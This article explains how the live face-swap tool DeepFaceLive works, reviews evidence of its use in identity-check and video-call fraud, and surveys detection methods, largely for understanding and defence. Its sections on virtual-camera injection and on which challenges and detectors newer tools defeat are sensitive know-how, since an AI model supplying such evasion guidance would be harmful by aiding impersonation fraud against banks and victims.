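# DeepFaceLive: the open-source live face-swap tool and its place in deepfake fraud

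## What is DeepFaceLive, and how does it swap a face during a live call?

DeepFaceLive is a free Windows program that replaces the face of a person on webcam with someone else's in real time. This face swap keeps the person's expression and head movement, so the new face smiles or turns when they do. People use the program in video calls and live streams. The resulting video is a deepfake, meaning that a neural network (software that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) has altered or invented a person's appearance or voice.

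DeepFaceLive's developer, who goes by iperov, published the program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, dates the project's repository, or folder of files, to 15 December 2020. In the program's *developer faq*, iperov describes working alone for eight months before the first release. In 2021, the Daily Dot, an online news outlet, reported that iperov had shown the interface on a deepfake forum in late April and had since put the tool on GitHub. A small group of creators was already using it, including a TikTok user who appeared as Arnold Schwarzenegger on a service that pairs strangers for video chats.

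The 2020 paper on DeepFaceLab, iperov's earlier face-swapping program, lists Ivan Perov as its first author. The name fits the handle and is the only clue to iperov's identity.

DeepFaceLive is under the GPL-3.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and share the code as long as they give recipients the same rights. iperov switched to that licence some time after first releasing the code, according to the commit log on the hosting site DagsHub. The last new feature, a mode that works from a single photo, seems to date from 2023. The later commits listed in RepoPilot's *iperov/DeepFaceLive* (2026) are a changed link and two edits to the README, the project's front page. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change of any kind to 8 November 2024. The repository is now archived and read-only, but people still run the program. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, recorded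 36 live sessions with it to test identity checks.

### One encoder, two decoders

DeepFaceLive relies on a separate program, DeepFaceLab, to learn faces beforehand. DeepFaceLab also makes face-swapped video offline. Its developers' paper, *DeepFaceLab* (2020), described it as the dominant face-swapping framework of the time.

Call the face to be shown A and the wearer B. The user collects many pictures $a$ of the first person and many pictures $b$ of the second. An encoder $E$ is a network that squeezes a picture of a face into a much shorter list of numbers, and a decoder is a network that turns such a list back into a picture. DeepFaceLab's basic design has one encoder for both people and a separate decoder for each, $D_A$ and $D_B$. Training adjusts all three networks to make this sum as small as possible:

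$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a \ell\big(D_A(E(a)),\, a\big) + \sum_b \ell\big(D_B(E(b)),\, b\big)$$

Here $\ell$ measures how much two pictures differ. DeepFaceLab combines a pixel-by-pixel difference with a measure of whether their structure matches. Training compresses a picture of A and rebuilds it with A's decoder, does the same for B with B's decoder, and penalises any difference from the originals.

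To swap the face, the program encodes a picture of the wearer, B, and passes the result to A's decoder, which produces $D_A(E(b))$. This works because the same encoder is used for both people, so its list of numbers tends to describe what varies in both sets of pictures, such as where the head points, how far the mouth is open and where the light comes from. Features peculiar to A, such as the set of the eyes or the texture of the skin, end up in $D_A$, which only ever draws A. If B is smiling in lamplight, $D_A$ draws A with the same expression and lighting.

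The formula has no term for the swap itself because nobody has a photograph of A making exactly B's expression at that instant to compare the result with. The *Frequently Asked Questions* for Faceswap, a separate open-source program of the same kind, explains that the training score reflects only how well the networks rebuild A from A and B from B. A good swap is a by-product of that training. The swap works as long as the wearer's codes resemble those $D_A$ received in training, and much of what goes wrong on a live call comes from codes that do not.

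DeepFaceLab offers a second design, LIAE, meant to carry the wearer's lighting over more faithfully. It uses one decoder for both people and separates them with two networks between the encoder and decoder. One network handles both people's faces, and the other handles only B's. For a picture of A, the decoder receives two copies of the shared network's output. For a picture of B, it receives one output from each network. To swap the face, the program sends B's picture through the shared network alone and duplicates the output, which is the pattern the decoder associates with A.

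For live use, the user exports the trained network as a face model, a .dfm file that lets DeepFaceLive produce one particular face. The file is about 700 megabytes, according to a plug-in's documentation, *DeepFaceLab and DeepFaceLive on Stable Diffusion*. A face model has to work for anyone at the camera, so the user trains it on pictures of the target and a large mixed collection of other people's faces. Ordinary DeepFaceLab work, by contrast, needs six hours or more of fresh training for every new pair of people, according to *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025). But training a face model takes at least 5,000 varied pictures of the target, according to the same study.

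Estimates of training time vary widely. The Faceswap developers estimate 12 to 48 hours on a graphics card and weeks on an ordinary processor. iperov was less optimistic in an older DeepFaceLive README, asking supporters to lend a computer with an RTX 2080 Ti or better, a high-end graphics card at the time, and promising one model a month in return. The estimates probably differ because the Faceswap developers and iperov had different face sizes and image quality in mind.

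The network can take days to train but only milliseconds to run, because training processes a huge number of faces and corrects the network's settings as it goes, while a live call needs just one forward run per frame. *Practical Digital Disguises* (2022), a project that used DeepFaceLab on recordings of patients, trained a model for 100,000 rounds and then for another 100,000 on each session's subject, with eight faces per round. Each set of 100,000 rounds therefore processed 800,000 faces. For each face, the computer runs the network forwards, then works backwards through it to correct its settings, which takes roughly twice as much computation as the forward run. The total is equivalent to about 2.4 million forward runs, which would take a little over 13 hours at 20 milliseconds each (an assumed figure).

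### One frame, from camera to call

DeepFaceLive splits the face swap among modules. Their file names, listed by RepoPilot, follow the order of the work. `CameraSource` takes a frame from the webcam. `FaceDetector` finds the face and draws a box around it. `FaceMarker` then places landmarks, which are points at fixed spots on the face, such as the corners of the eyes and the edge of the lips. An entry in DeepFaceLive's *Releases* records an update to Google's FaceMesh, a landmark model that puts 468 points on a face.

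`FaceAligner` uses the landmarks to shift, turn and scale the face until it sits upright in a square crop, with the eyes and mouth roughly where they were in the face model's training crops. The model does badly with faces aligned any other way. `FaceSwapDFM` then runs the model on the crop to produce the new face.

`FaceMerger` has to put that face into the original frame. It undoes the alignment, so that the new face regains the tilt and size of the wearer's own, and shifts its colours towards those of the surrounding skin. A mask decides which pixels change. If $m$ is the mask's value at some pixel, between 0 and 1, $s$ the swapped face and $f$ the original frame, the usual blending rule is

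$$\text{output} = m\,s + (1-m)\,f.$$

In the middle of the face, $m$ is 1 and only the new face shows. Towards the edge, $m$ falls to 0 and the new face fades into the wearer's own skin. The hair, ears and neck are always the wearer's own.

Finally, `StreamOutput` displays the finished frame in a window. As iperov explains in DeepFaceLive's *for video calls*, the program supplies only this window, which lags slightly because processing takes time. Getting the picture into a call requires a virtual camera, a separate piece of software that other programs treat as a webcam but that can deliver any video. The call program receives frames from something listed as a camera, and the listing alone doesn't show whether the source is a real lens or a window on the desktop.

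The time budget is more forgiving than it looks. At 25 frames a second a new frame arrives every 40 milliseconds, and one might think that detection, landmarks, alignment, swap and merging all have to fit into that interval. They do not. iperov compares the modules to a conveyor belt in the *developer faq*: each runs as a separate process and passes its frame on, so the frame rate of the whole equals that of the slowest module. Suppose detection takes 12 milliseconds, landmarks 6, alignment 2, the swap 35 and merging 15. The total is 70 milliseconds, but no stage exceeds 40, and the program keeps up 25 frames a second. If the swap slowed to 50 milliseconds, the rate would drop to 20 frames a second however quick the other stages were. (These timings are invented, and on a real machine the modules also compete for the same graphics card.)

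The conveyor belt does not shorten the delay. Each frame in the example still comes out at least 70 milliseconds after the camera took it, and the user has to delay the sound to match, which is why the output module has an adjustable delay. In sessions that Firc and colleagues recorded, people asked to make a gesture took a median of 3.1 seconds to pass the software's check with their own face and 4.0 seconds with DeepFaceLive. That difference also includes the effects of the virtual camera and the user's reactions, so it does not measure the program's speed alone.

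The face model also limits sharpness, because it draws the face at a fixed size. DeepFaceLive's *Releases* include a model named KEANU_REEVES_320, and the number presumably gives the width in pixels. If the wearer sits close to the camera in video 720 pixels high, the face might fill a square 480 pixels wide, and the program has to enlarge the 320-pixel face by half in each direction. The model supplies 102,400 pixels and the frame needs 230,400, so more than half of the face the viewer sees is interpolated, and the skin looks smoother than the sweater below it. With a 128-pixel model, the program would have to enlarge the face to 3.75 times its size in each direction. The loss of sharpness doesn't matter when the face appears in a small tile in a twelve-person meeting.

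### Three modes and what they need

The trained face model is the original mode and takes the most preparation, unless the user chooses a ready-made one from iperov's public library. In DeepFaceLive's README, iperov recommends that users train their own model if they want higher quality or a closer match.

The later mode, called Insight in the program, needs only one photo of the face to be shown and no training on that person. Tools of this type use a face-recognition network to reduce the photo to an embedding, a list of numbers that describes whose face it is. A second network, already trained on many people, then redraws the wearer's face to fit that description. Firc and colleagues describe the same approach in FaceFusion, a rival program. One photo doesn't show how the person's face creases in a laugh or looks from the side, so the network has to guess. A face model trained on thousands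 of pictures of the person should produce a closer likeness, though iperov publishes no side-by-side measurements of the two modes.

Face Animator animates a still picture supplied by the user, using the movements of the user's own face or of a face in a video. This is not strictly a face swap, because the hair and background also come from the picture. iperov writes that "the quality is not the best" and that every pair of faces needs its own tuning, and recommends the mode for memes and funny videos.

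It is also the only mode for which the README gives a speed: 25 frames a second on a graphics card rated at 35 TFLOPS, or 35 trillion arithmetic operations a second. An Nvidia RTX 3090 has about that rating, which is between four and five times that of an RTX 2070. For the program in general, iperov recommends either the RTX 2070 or AMD's Radeon RX 5700 XT. Those two cards date from 2018 and 2019, respectively, and an ordinary gaming computer in 2026 is likely to exceed them.

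iperov's stated minimum is lower still: any graphics card that supports DirectX 12 (Windows' standard interface to graphics hardware), a modern processor, Windows 10, and 4 gigabytes of memory with a paging file (disk space that stands in for memory) of at least 32 gigabytes. A separate build for Nvidia cards runs faster and supports models down to the GT 730, an entry-level card from 2014, though the frame rate on such a card may be poor. There are also instructions for building the program on Linux.

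The equipment is ordinary, and so are many of the uses. The *Daily Dot* compared the program with Snap Camera, which put Snapchat's face filters on a webcam picture, and streamers and pranksters used it for similar entertainment. Offline face swapping has more serious uses. *Practical Digital Disguises* replaced patients' faces in video recordings with those of other characters to protect their privacy, which works better than a black bar when facial movements matter. Film is another obvious use, and DeepFaceLab's developers advertise cinema-quality results. Research on live swapping has since moved past DeepFaceLive's methods. *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (2026) presents a newer system for film production, AI-generated dramas and live streaming, and acknowledges in its ethics statement that efficient streaming may make impersonation easier.

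### Where the swap shows

A live swap looks worse than an offline one. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* concluded this about real-time methods in general in 2025. The quality differs because someone making a film with DeepFaceLab can repair the mask by hand, run a slow model and throw away bad frames, while on a call every frame goes out as it is.

Firc and colleagues list the flaws that remain in current tools: flicker, errors along the edge of the mask, a likeness that drifts when the head turns far, and failures around objects in front of the face. Each has a plausible origin in one of the stages above. When a hand passes over the mouth, the software has to guess the positions of the landmarks beneath it, and the network, which was trained to generate faces rather than fingers, may draw lips over the knuckles or blur the two together. In a steep profile,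 half the landmarks are out of sight, so the alignment becomes unstable, and the target's training pictures may include few such views. Flicker can arise when landmarks jump by a pixel or two between frames, which shifts the whole pasted face. Designers of identity checks exploit these weaknesses by asking customers to turn their head or cover an eye.

The swap also works less well when the wearer and the borrowed face are poorly matched. Since the program replaces only the inner part of the face, a narrow face on a broad head keeps the broad head's outline, and colour matching only partly corrects a large difference in skin tone. Firc and colleagues matched every wearer to the borrowed face by gender and ethnic group, because a mismatch in either most reliably breaks a swap, so their results reflect fairly favourable conditions. If a wearer picks a famous face from a list without regard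 to fit, the result will probably look less convincing and more like a mask.

DeepFaceLive alters only the video, so the user's voice stays the same. For calls, iperov instructs users to delay their microphone audio until it matches the lip movements on screen. Someone who has never heard the person whose face is shown couldn't detect the swap from the voice, but a colleague or relative would notice the wrong voice at the first sentence.

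## What do threat reports show about its use in fraud?

A fraudster can use a live face swap to deceive either a person on a video call or a bank's identity-checking software. On a call, the victim believes they are talking to a boss, a friend or a new romantic partner, and sends money. A bank or cryptocurrency exchange must make a KYC ("know your customer") check before opening an account, and the fraudster tries to pass it. The applicant usually photographs an identity document, then shows their face to the camera. Software compares the two and runs a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. A criminal who passes with someone else's face and papers can borrow in that person's name or launder money through the account.

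Fake video can reach a KYC check in two ways. In a presentation attack, a real camera films something fake, such as a mask or a video on a screen. In an injection attack, fake video replaces the camera's picture, for instance through a virtual camera. SC Media's *Deepfake face swap attacks on ID verification systems up 704% in 2023* reports that injection is harder to detect. A camera filming a mask or a screen may pick up an edge or some glare, but injected video bypasses the applicant's camera.

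Police are best placed to establish whether criminals use DeepFaceLive, because they seize the computers. No known police or court record names it as the tool in a fraud, even in Hong Kong and mainland China, where several of the best-known cases occurred, though court files may name programs that the press never reported. The most direct evidence available comes from a security company and a news outlet that watched fraudsters and named the program. Researchers' tests are weaker evidence because they show what the program can do, not who uses it. Cases in which police mention only "deepfake technology" are weaker still, because more than a hundred programs fit that description.

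### Fraud against identity checks

In August 2023, Hong Kong police broke up a gang that had allegedly used stolen identities and an AI face-swapping program to apply for loans online. In the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, the security secretary called this the first detected case of AI face-swapping and put the number of arrests at nine. The Standard's earlier article, *Six arrested for defrauding HK$200,000 using deepfake face swap program*, reports that the gang opened 54 bank accounts with identity cards stolen from at least eight people and made up to 90 loan applications to 20 lenders. Four succeeded, for a total of HK$200,000 (about US$26,000). This low success rate does not measure how well the face swap worked, because lenders also refuse applications for other reasons.

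Another Hong Kong gang seems to have had more success with still pictures. Police arrested eight people in April 2025 on suspicion of putting merged face images on forged identity documents, according to *インシデント 1066*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI. Of 44 account applications, 30 passed the online identity check. The alleged method altered the photo on the document, which DeepFaceLive does not do.

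Mainland Chinese courts have dealt with related cases. Internet Info Agency's *College Student Sentenced for Illegally Buying AI Tech to Steal $7,000* (2026) relays a state television report about a student, surnamed Wu, who bought software from an illegal website and used it to turn still photos into moving video. The video, which required no live performer, got past the face check on a bank's payment platform.

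Some articles about Chinese cases mention DeepFaceLive, but only as an example. BTW Media, writing about a prosecution that ended in prison terms of about a year, listed it among widely available face-swapping apps, along with Hugging Face, which is actually a website for sharing AI models. BestHub's *AI Deepfake Scams* mentions it after the story of a Fuzhou businessman who sent 4.3 million yuan to a supposed friend on a video call. A hurried reader could mistake either article for evidence that the criminals used DeepFaceLive.

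#### iProov's ranking

The claim that criminals favour DeepFaceLive rests largely on the work of iProov, a British company that sells face-based identity checks. In its 2024 threat report, iProov named SwapFace, DeepFaceLive and Swapstream as the most common tools in face-swap attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric ID firms face the music on growing threat of generative AI*. These attacks rose 704% from the first half of 2023 to the second, according to iProov's *704% increase in face swap attacks reported as use of deepfakes skyrockets* (2024).

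A rise of 704% means 8.04 times as many attacks. That could be 25 attacks growing to 201, or 25,000 growing to 201,000, because iProov's announcement gives no count for either half-year. iProov did put "indiscriminate" attacks at 50,000 to 100,000 a month across 2022 and 2023, but didn't say how many involved a face swap. The percentage also doesn't show whether any attack succeeded. If iProov gained customers during the year, or got better at recognising face swaps, its count would have risen even if criminals had changed nothing. The count also leaves out any face swap that iProov failed to detect.

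The ranking does not give each tool's share of attacks. SC Media reported that iProov was monitoring more than 110 face-swap tools and repositories, so one of the top three might account for a third of the attacks or a twentieth. The coverage also does not explain how iProov identified the program that produced a given video. iProov may have relied partly on fraudsters' recommendations to one another, since its analysts also follow the groups where fraudsters trade advice.

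iProov sells the defence, and its report described AI-based verification as essential and human-led checks as no longer reliable. That gives the company a reason to make the threat look large. It has no obvious reason to name DeepFaceLive instead of some other free program, however, so the list of tools deserves more trust than the growth rate does.

The following year's summary, iProov's *Threat Intelligence Key Trends 2025* (2025), reported 127 tracked tools, up from 110, and 300% more face-swap attacks than in 2023. If the company's percentages count the same thing in both years, growth appears to have slowed, although the report's heading says the spread of these attacks continues to accelerate. If the first half of 2023 had 1 unit of attacks, the second half had 8.04 and the whole year 9.04. A 300% rise makes 2024 four times as large, at about 36.2 units, or an average of 18.1 per half-year.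 That is 2.25 times the level of late 2023, compared with an eightfold rise within 2023.

The same summary gives one of iProov's few absolute numbers. "Native camera" attacks, which feed fake video to an identity check on a phone, peaked at 785 in a single week in the second quarter of 2024. Large percentages can come from numbers this small. iProov does not say how many of the 785 attacks used a face swap.

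*Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026), iProov's announcement of the 2026 edition, reports that injection attacks on Apple's mobile devices rose by 1,151% between the second half of 2024 and the second half of 2025. The tools it names are Kling AI and Nano Banana, which generate video and images. It does not give a new ranking of face-swap programs, so the ranking that placed DeepFaceLive near the top describes 2023.

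#### What the tools can do

*Unmasking Cybercrime*, a study hosted by the World Economic Forum and published in January 2026, covers 17 face-swapping tools that people were discussing on darknet forums, Telegram and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. Five offered genuine real-time swapping, and three of those could send the result into a live identity check. Six of the 17 preserved subtle expressions well. About 11 were meant for entertainment, such as memes and live streams.

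The researchers withheld the tools' names to limit misuse, so it is unclear whether DeepFaceLive was in the sample. It would qualify as a real-time tool, but it might not belong with the three because it has no virtual camera of its own.

These counts come from the tools' own documentation and websites, and the researchers did not test the claims. Makers tend to overstate what their products can do, so five may be an upper limit for the sample. The study is also somewhat inconsistent about its method, because the researchers write that tools "consistently" responded late to prompts during checks, which they would be unlikely to learn from documentation.

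They conclude that current tools have limited ability to get past advanced KYC systems, which give unpredictable prompts and check the device for tampering, but warn that this may not last. The finding is more credible because security firms such as Group-IB and Trend Micro, which have little commercial reason to play down the threat, took part in the work. The finding does not cover weaker systems. In a test that the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI added in December 2025, iProov's team passed a mobile identity check with a different face-swap program, according to SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025).

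Firc and colleagues did test identity checks with DeepFaceLive itself, but the choice of program was the researchers' own.

### Fraud on video calls

The most direct evidence of its use in calls comes from reporters. 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here*, which draws on material from a fraud-focused Telegram channel, opens with a man using a deepfaked face to compliment an elderly woman on Skype. In what appears to be the same article, 404 Media named DeepFaceLive and DeepLiveCam as tools that fraudsters run on laptops with a modern graphics chip. Fraudsters had several other options and seemed to move from app to app. This is good evidence that some scammers use DeepFaceLive, but it doesn't connect the program to a particular theft.

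Belshaw's *Real-time deepfake videos for fun and exploitation* quotes a WIRED report on the Yahoo Boys, a loose group of online scammers. David Maimon, a professor at Georgia State University who also works for an identity verification firm, had followed them on Telegram for more than four years and saw them move from deepfake clips to live deepfake calls.

Scammers can also buy software made for them. 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* describes Haotian AI, a live face-swap program that works on WhatsApp, Zoom and Teams and whose sellers market it to scammers. The Record's *Hong Kong police bust fraud ring that used face-swapping tech* reports that the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime found more than ten providers selling deepfake software on Telegram specifically to criminal groups in Southeast Asia. With so many suppliers, it is hard to tell from a live face swap alone which program a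 scammer used.

#### The Hong Kong romance ring

In October 2024, Hong Kong police said they had arrested 27 people over a romance scam that took more than HK$360 million (about US$46 million). The gang sent victims AI-generated photos of attractive strangers, then steered them towards a fake cryptocurrency platform, police said in RTHK's *'Syndicate used deepfake to defraud through romance'* (2024). When victims asked for a video call, the scammers used deepfake technology to change their own faces and voices, according to a police superintendent quoted by The Record.

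Dark Reading's *Hong Kong Crime Ring Swindles Victims Out of $46M* (2024) described the ring's deepfakes as real-time. That is plausible, because a recording could hardly respond to a victim in a romantic conversation. The case is probably the best-documented large fraud involving live swaps, but police named no program in their statements. Even if the ring used DeepFaceLive, the scammers needed something else to change their voices. RTHK reported that the ring hired digital media graduates as technology specialists, who could have handled a demanding setup.

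The HK$360 million loss came from the whole scheme, which also used photos, messages and a fake platform. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of it depended on the video calls. A few months later, police arrested 31 people from another deepfake romance ring that had taken HK$34 million, according to The Standard's *31 arrested for fraud and money laundering involving 34mn including HKPL footballer*.

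#### Arup and the recorded meeting

The most famous deepfake call was probably not live. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message from someone posing as the chief financial officer (CFO). The employee joined a video conference with what looked like the CFO and several colleagues, then authorised transfers of about HK$200 million.

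Early opinions differed. iProov's chief scientist, Andrew Newell, said in TNW's *Deepfake ‘face swap’ attacks surged 704% last year, study finds* (2024) that the fraudsters had likely used face-swap technology, though this was unconfirmed. Trend Micro, in *深偽 (Deepfake) 詐騙了銀行 2,500 萬美元,接下來呢?*, thought a live call unlikely. It suspected that the fraudsters had prepared the video beforehand, because most tools of the kind it considered needed about 30 seconds to generate a few sentences.

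The Hong Kong Government told legislators in June 2024 that police had come to the same view. Police believed the fraudsters had made the conference from public video clips and the voice of the impersonated officer. The employee and the fraudsters never interacted on screen. The fraudsters gave their instruction, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. China Daily (2024), which names Arup, also calls the conference pre-recorded. Newell may still have been right about the technique, since a recording can contain a face swap. But the fraud didn't require a live program such as DeepFaceLive, and police have not named the tool used.

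The Hong Kong Government described a similar case from May 2024. An employee of a trading company spent nearly 30 minutes in a video conference with a fake chief financial officer and transferred almost HK$4 million. Police believe that this fraudster, too, altered public videos and played them during the call.

#### Real faces, replayed

An even larger series of thefts relied mainly on genuine video. *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers*, an FBI alert of 12 November 2026, describes a scheme the bureau calls FaceStealer. Hackers working for North Korea take over a victim's messaging account and invite the victim's contacts to a fake Zoom or Teams meeting. There they play secretly recorded webcam footage of earlier victims, so each contact sees a familiar face. They then claim there is a technical fault and send a "fix" by text that installs malicious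 software. They also record the contact to use the footage on the next target.

The FBI seized more than 900 such recordings and put the thefts at over $400 million in cryptocurrency in 18 months. The hackers have begun to add deepfakes of well-known people in the industry, but the scheme still relies overwhelmingly on stolen footage. As in the Arup case, the fraudsters found a reason for the person on screen not to talk with the victim and gave the instructions in writing. A live face swap is most useful to a scammer who can't avoid a video conversation, as in a romance scam.

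National totals do not separate these methods. The FBI reported 22,364 AI-related complaints for 2025, with losses of nearly $893 million. The category covers AI in general, so it presumably includes cloned voices, generated photos and machine-written messages as well as face swaps. The totals also depend on what victims noticed. Someone fooled by a good face swap might never mention AI, and FaceStealer victims could easily report real footage as a deepfake.

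Hong Kong police received three fraud cases related to deepfake technology in 2024, compared with 9,204 cases of telephone deception with losses of HK$2.91 billion, according to the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ11*, another written answer to a legislator. This count is narrower than iProov's percentages and very small beside them, but one case can involve a ring with victims in several countries, and police can count only the deepfakes that someone recognised.

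## How well can a live face swap be detected?

Detectors of live face swaps are either passive or active. A passive detector examines the incoming video for flaws left by the swap, such as a blurred seam along the jaw. An active detector changes something at the other end of the call, such as the light on the person's face or how steady their phone is, and checks whether the face responds as a real one would.

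Researchers usually score a detector by its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake video as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

*FakeBuster* (Mehta, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) was an early passive detection tool for video calls. It records the part of the screen that shows a caller's face and gives each run of 30 frames a score from 0 to 1. It reached an AUC of about 0.91, but the test videos came from the same collections as its training videos, and the researchers didn't use DeepFaceLive to make their own fakes.

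Passive detectors often do much worse on fakes unlike those they were trained on. In *GOTCHA* (Mittal, Hegde and Memon, 2022), a passive detector called SBI did no better than chance (AUC 0.50) on videos of people covering their faces or turning their heads. In a later test, reported in *Shaking the Fake* (Xie and Luo, 2024), SBI judged 96% of videos correctly when the fakes came from a research program called HifiFace, and 84% when they came from DeepFaceLive. The other five passive detectors in that test scored between 68% and 83% on DeepFaceLive. Active methods are meant to avoid this dependence on familiar fakes.

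### A pattern in the eye

The cornea reflects light, so a person facing a bright screen has a tiny image of it in each eye. *Detection of Real-Time Deepfakes in Video Conferencing with Active Probing* (Guo, Wang and Lyu, 2022) describes a test that uses this reflection. The host of a call briefly shares a simple shape on a white background. Software then finds the other person's eyes, cuts out each iris and converts the reflection to black and white, so that the colour of the room light matters less. It compares the result with copies of the shape at several sizes. A poor match suggests a face swap, because the swapping network draws eyes like those in its training pictures, whatever is on the screen.

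The researchers recorded two people on Zoom and made fakes from the recordings with DeepFaceLive and Avatarify, a program that animates a still photo. The shapes appeared in the real eyes, and the fake eyes had almost no correlation with them. The method was tested on DeepFaceLive itself, but with only two people and no published error rate.

Distance is a serious problem because the reflection shrinks quickly. The two people sat about 30 centimetres from the screen, where the researchers calculate that the reflection covers roughly 256 pixels (16 by 16). At 60 centimetres, the same formula gives about 4 by 4, which is probably too small to tell a triangle from a diamond. Guo and colleagues also suggest showing the date and time as text, so that an attacker couldn't predict the pattern and paste it into the eyes, but even 16 by 16 pixels would barely hold a few letters.

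### Asking for a gesture

A simpler approach is to ask the caller to do something that a face swap renders badly. Mirsky (2022), in *DF-Captcha*, proposed an automatic version, named after the CAPTCHA puzzles that websites use to keep out bots:

1. A call looks suspicious, perhaps because the caller is new or is hiding where they are calling from.
2. The software plays a recorded request, such as to press on the nose, drop an object or turn around.
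3. It cuts out the few frames that show the response and compares them with footage of real people doing the same thing.
4. The person receiving the call sees the result and the clip, and can ask for another challenge.

Mirsky tried some of these challenges on one program that animates a photo, and published screenshots but no error rate. The trial did not include DeepFaceLive. A follow-up paper, *Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023), tested the idea on voice calls and left video for future work.

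For *GOTCHA*, Mittal and colleagues filmed 47 people doing eight challenges, including covering the face with a hand, sticking out the tongue and shining a flashing light on the face. They then used three programs, including DeepFaceLab, to put each person's face on the others, producing nearly 56,000 fake videos. They didn't test DeepFaceLive itself.

Forty-three people who had passed a short test on spotting flaws judged a sample of the videos. They were right 81% of the time, and their ratings had an AUC of 0.886. Covering the face worked best and the flashing light worst, partly because the light led people to mistake genuine videos for fakes. The researchers' own software reached an AUC of 0.801 by comparing each fake with a genuine recording of the same person doing the same challenge. Few real checks would have this advantage, since a bank, for example, has no such recording of a new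 customer.

The software detected fakes mainly by actions missing from the video. When someone put a hand over their face, DeepFaceLab often drew the face on top of the hand, and the software recognised the gesture in only 11% of the fakes. Mittal and colleagues spent about three weeks training a stronger version of DeepFaceLab, with a separate network to mark out objects in front of the face. This version handled hands much better, but a series of four different challenges still revealed the fakes. The extra training needs a large supply of varied footage, so the stronger version mainly threatens celebrities and people who willingly lend their faces.

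Recruiters already use the hand test without any software. Dawid Moczadło, the cofounder of a security company, noticed the edges of a job candidate's face blurring and asked the candidate to put a hand in front of it, according to Fortune (2025). The candidate ignored the request twice, and Moczadło ended the interview. In another Fortune (2025) article, a candidate left the call as soon as the recruiter asked them to wave a hand. In both cases the refusal was stronger evidence than the image, though an honest candidate might also find the request odd.

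### A vibrating phone

Xie and Luo's method, SFake, only requires the other person on the call to hold still for about four seconds. The call app switches their phone's vibration on and off in a random rhythm. This moves the phone by only about a thousandth of a millimetre, but that is enough to soften sharp edges in the camera's picture. SFake selects small areas of the face with strong edges, measures their sharpness frame by frame, and checks whether it rises and falls with the vibration. A real face blurs in time with the vibration, but a swapped face doesn't, because the network redraws it without such slight changes in blur.

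The researchers filmed 15 people with eight models of phone and cut the recordings into 1,500 clips. They then made 1,500 fakes with each of five face-swap programs, including DeepFaceLive. SFake classified at least 95% of clips correctly for every program, with the highest score, 98.8%, for DeepFaceLive. That score is somewhat inflated because all the fakes used to train SFake came from DeepFaceLive. The results for the other four programs are better evidence that the method works on fakes from programs it wasn't trained on.

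The test conditions also made detection easier, because the phone stood in a holder 20 centimetres from the face. When someone held the phone in their hand, accuracy fell to 58%, barely better than guessing. It returned to 92% after the researchers made the measured areas follow the outline of the face. Accuracy also dropped sharply when they reduced the video below 1920 by 1080 pixels, as a call app may do on a poor connection. The method assumes that the impostor is filming with a phone, but DeepFaceLive runs on a Windows computer, where the usual webcam has no motor to vibrate.

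### Tests on current tools

The eye test, *GOTCHA* and SFake studies all used fakes made from recordings. In 2026, Firc and colleagues tested live fakes, sending the output of DeepFaceLive and FaceFusion through a virtual camera into a working identity check. Six volunteers recorded 108 sessions, of which 72 were attacks. In each session, the volunteer sat still for two seconds, then made at least five random gestures. A passive detector that had not been trained on either program's output scored the video throughout, so the system combined gesture challenges with passive detection.

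The detector had an AUC of 0.878 while people sat still and an average AUC of 0.988 across the gestures. The complete system accepted 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. These figures cover only completed checks, because the study excluded sessions in which someone ran out of time.

Some gestures helped more than others, as these AUCs show:

| What the person did | DeepFaceLive | FaceFusion |
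|---|---|---|
| Sat still | 0.847 | 0.910 |
| Changed expression | 0.871 | 0.924 |
| Turned or leaned the head | 0.927 | 0.943 |
| Covered part of the face | 0.882 | 0.840 |
| Did two things at once | 0.932 | 0.867 |

With only six people, most of these differences could be chance. The clearest is the fall for FaceFusion when people covered part of the face, the gesture that had worked best in *GOTCHA*. This is probably because FaceFusion was running with a mask that keeps hands in front of the swapped face, although the researchers didn't repeat the test without the mask. A recruiter who relies on the hand test alone may be relying on a weakness that newer tools have partly fixed. But covering the face did slow the attackers down, and response time alone gave an AUC of 0.732 over a whole session.

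A passive method from 2025 tracks where a caller seems to be looking instead of checking for flaws in the picture. People tend to look at the other person's face more while listening than while speaking. In *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking*, Kohler, Vijaykumar and Imtiaz recorded conversations of about 11 minutes with 47 volunteers, then swapped the volunteers' faces using DeepFaceLive and a second program, FaceShifter. They estimated where on the screen each real or swapped face seemed to be looking. With DeepFaceLive, the estimated gaze was spread more widely around the other person's nose than in the genuine video. The detector was right 82% of the time, which is too low for use on its own, but its results could add to other evidence.

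### Do people notice?

Nobody seems to have measured how often people notice a live face swap during a real call. The closest studies use recorded clips, and in most of them viewers are asked to look for fakes. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly judged 72% of deepfakes and 79% of real videos, and were equally confident about both. In *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (2026), people caught about 71% of the fakes and rarely mistook a real video for a fake, performing better than the automated detectors.

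People on a work call aren't looking for fakes. In *Using deepfakes for experiments in the social sciences*, students watched a lecture, and some unknowingly saw a deepfaked lecturer. When researchers asked what the study was about, no students suspected manipulation, and they rated the fake as more authentic than the original. Warnings may not help much. In an experiment with 1,093 UK residents, described by PsyPost, even viewers who knew to expect a deepfake had only a limited ability to spot it.

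On a live call, a suspicious person can ask questions, which they can't do with a clip, but they have less time to study the picture, which is often in a small window. The anecdotal evidence is mixed. The recruiters who caught a face swap are one example, but HCAMag's *She beat 261 applicants for the job. She wasn't real* describes a man named Moore who changed his face and voice live and got through a video interview as a woman called Jackie.

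### Why most alarms would be false

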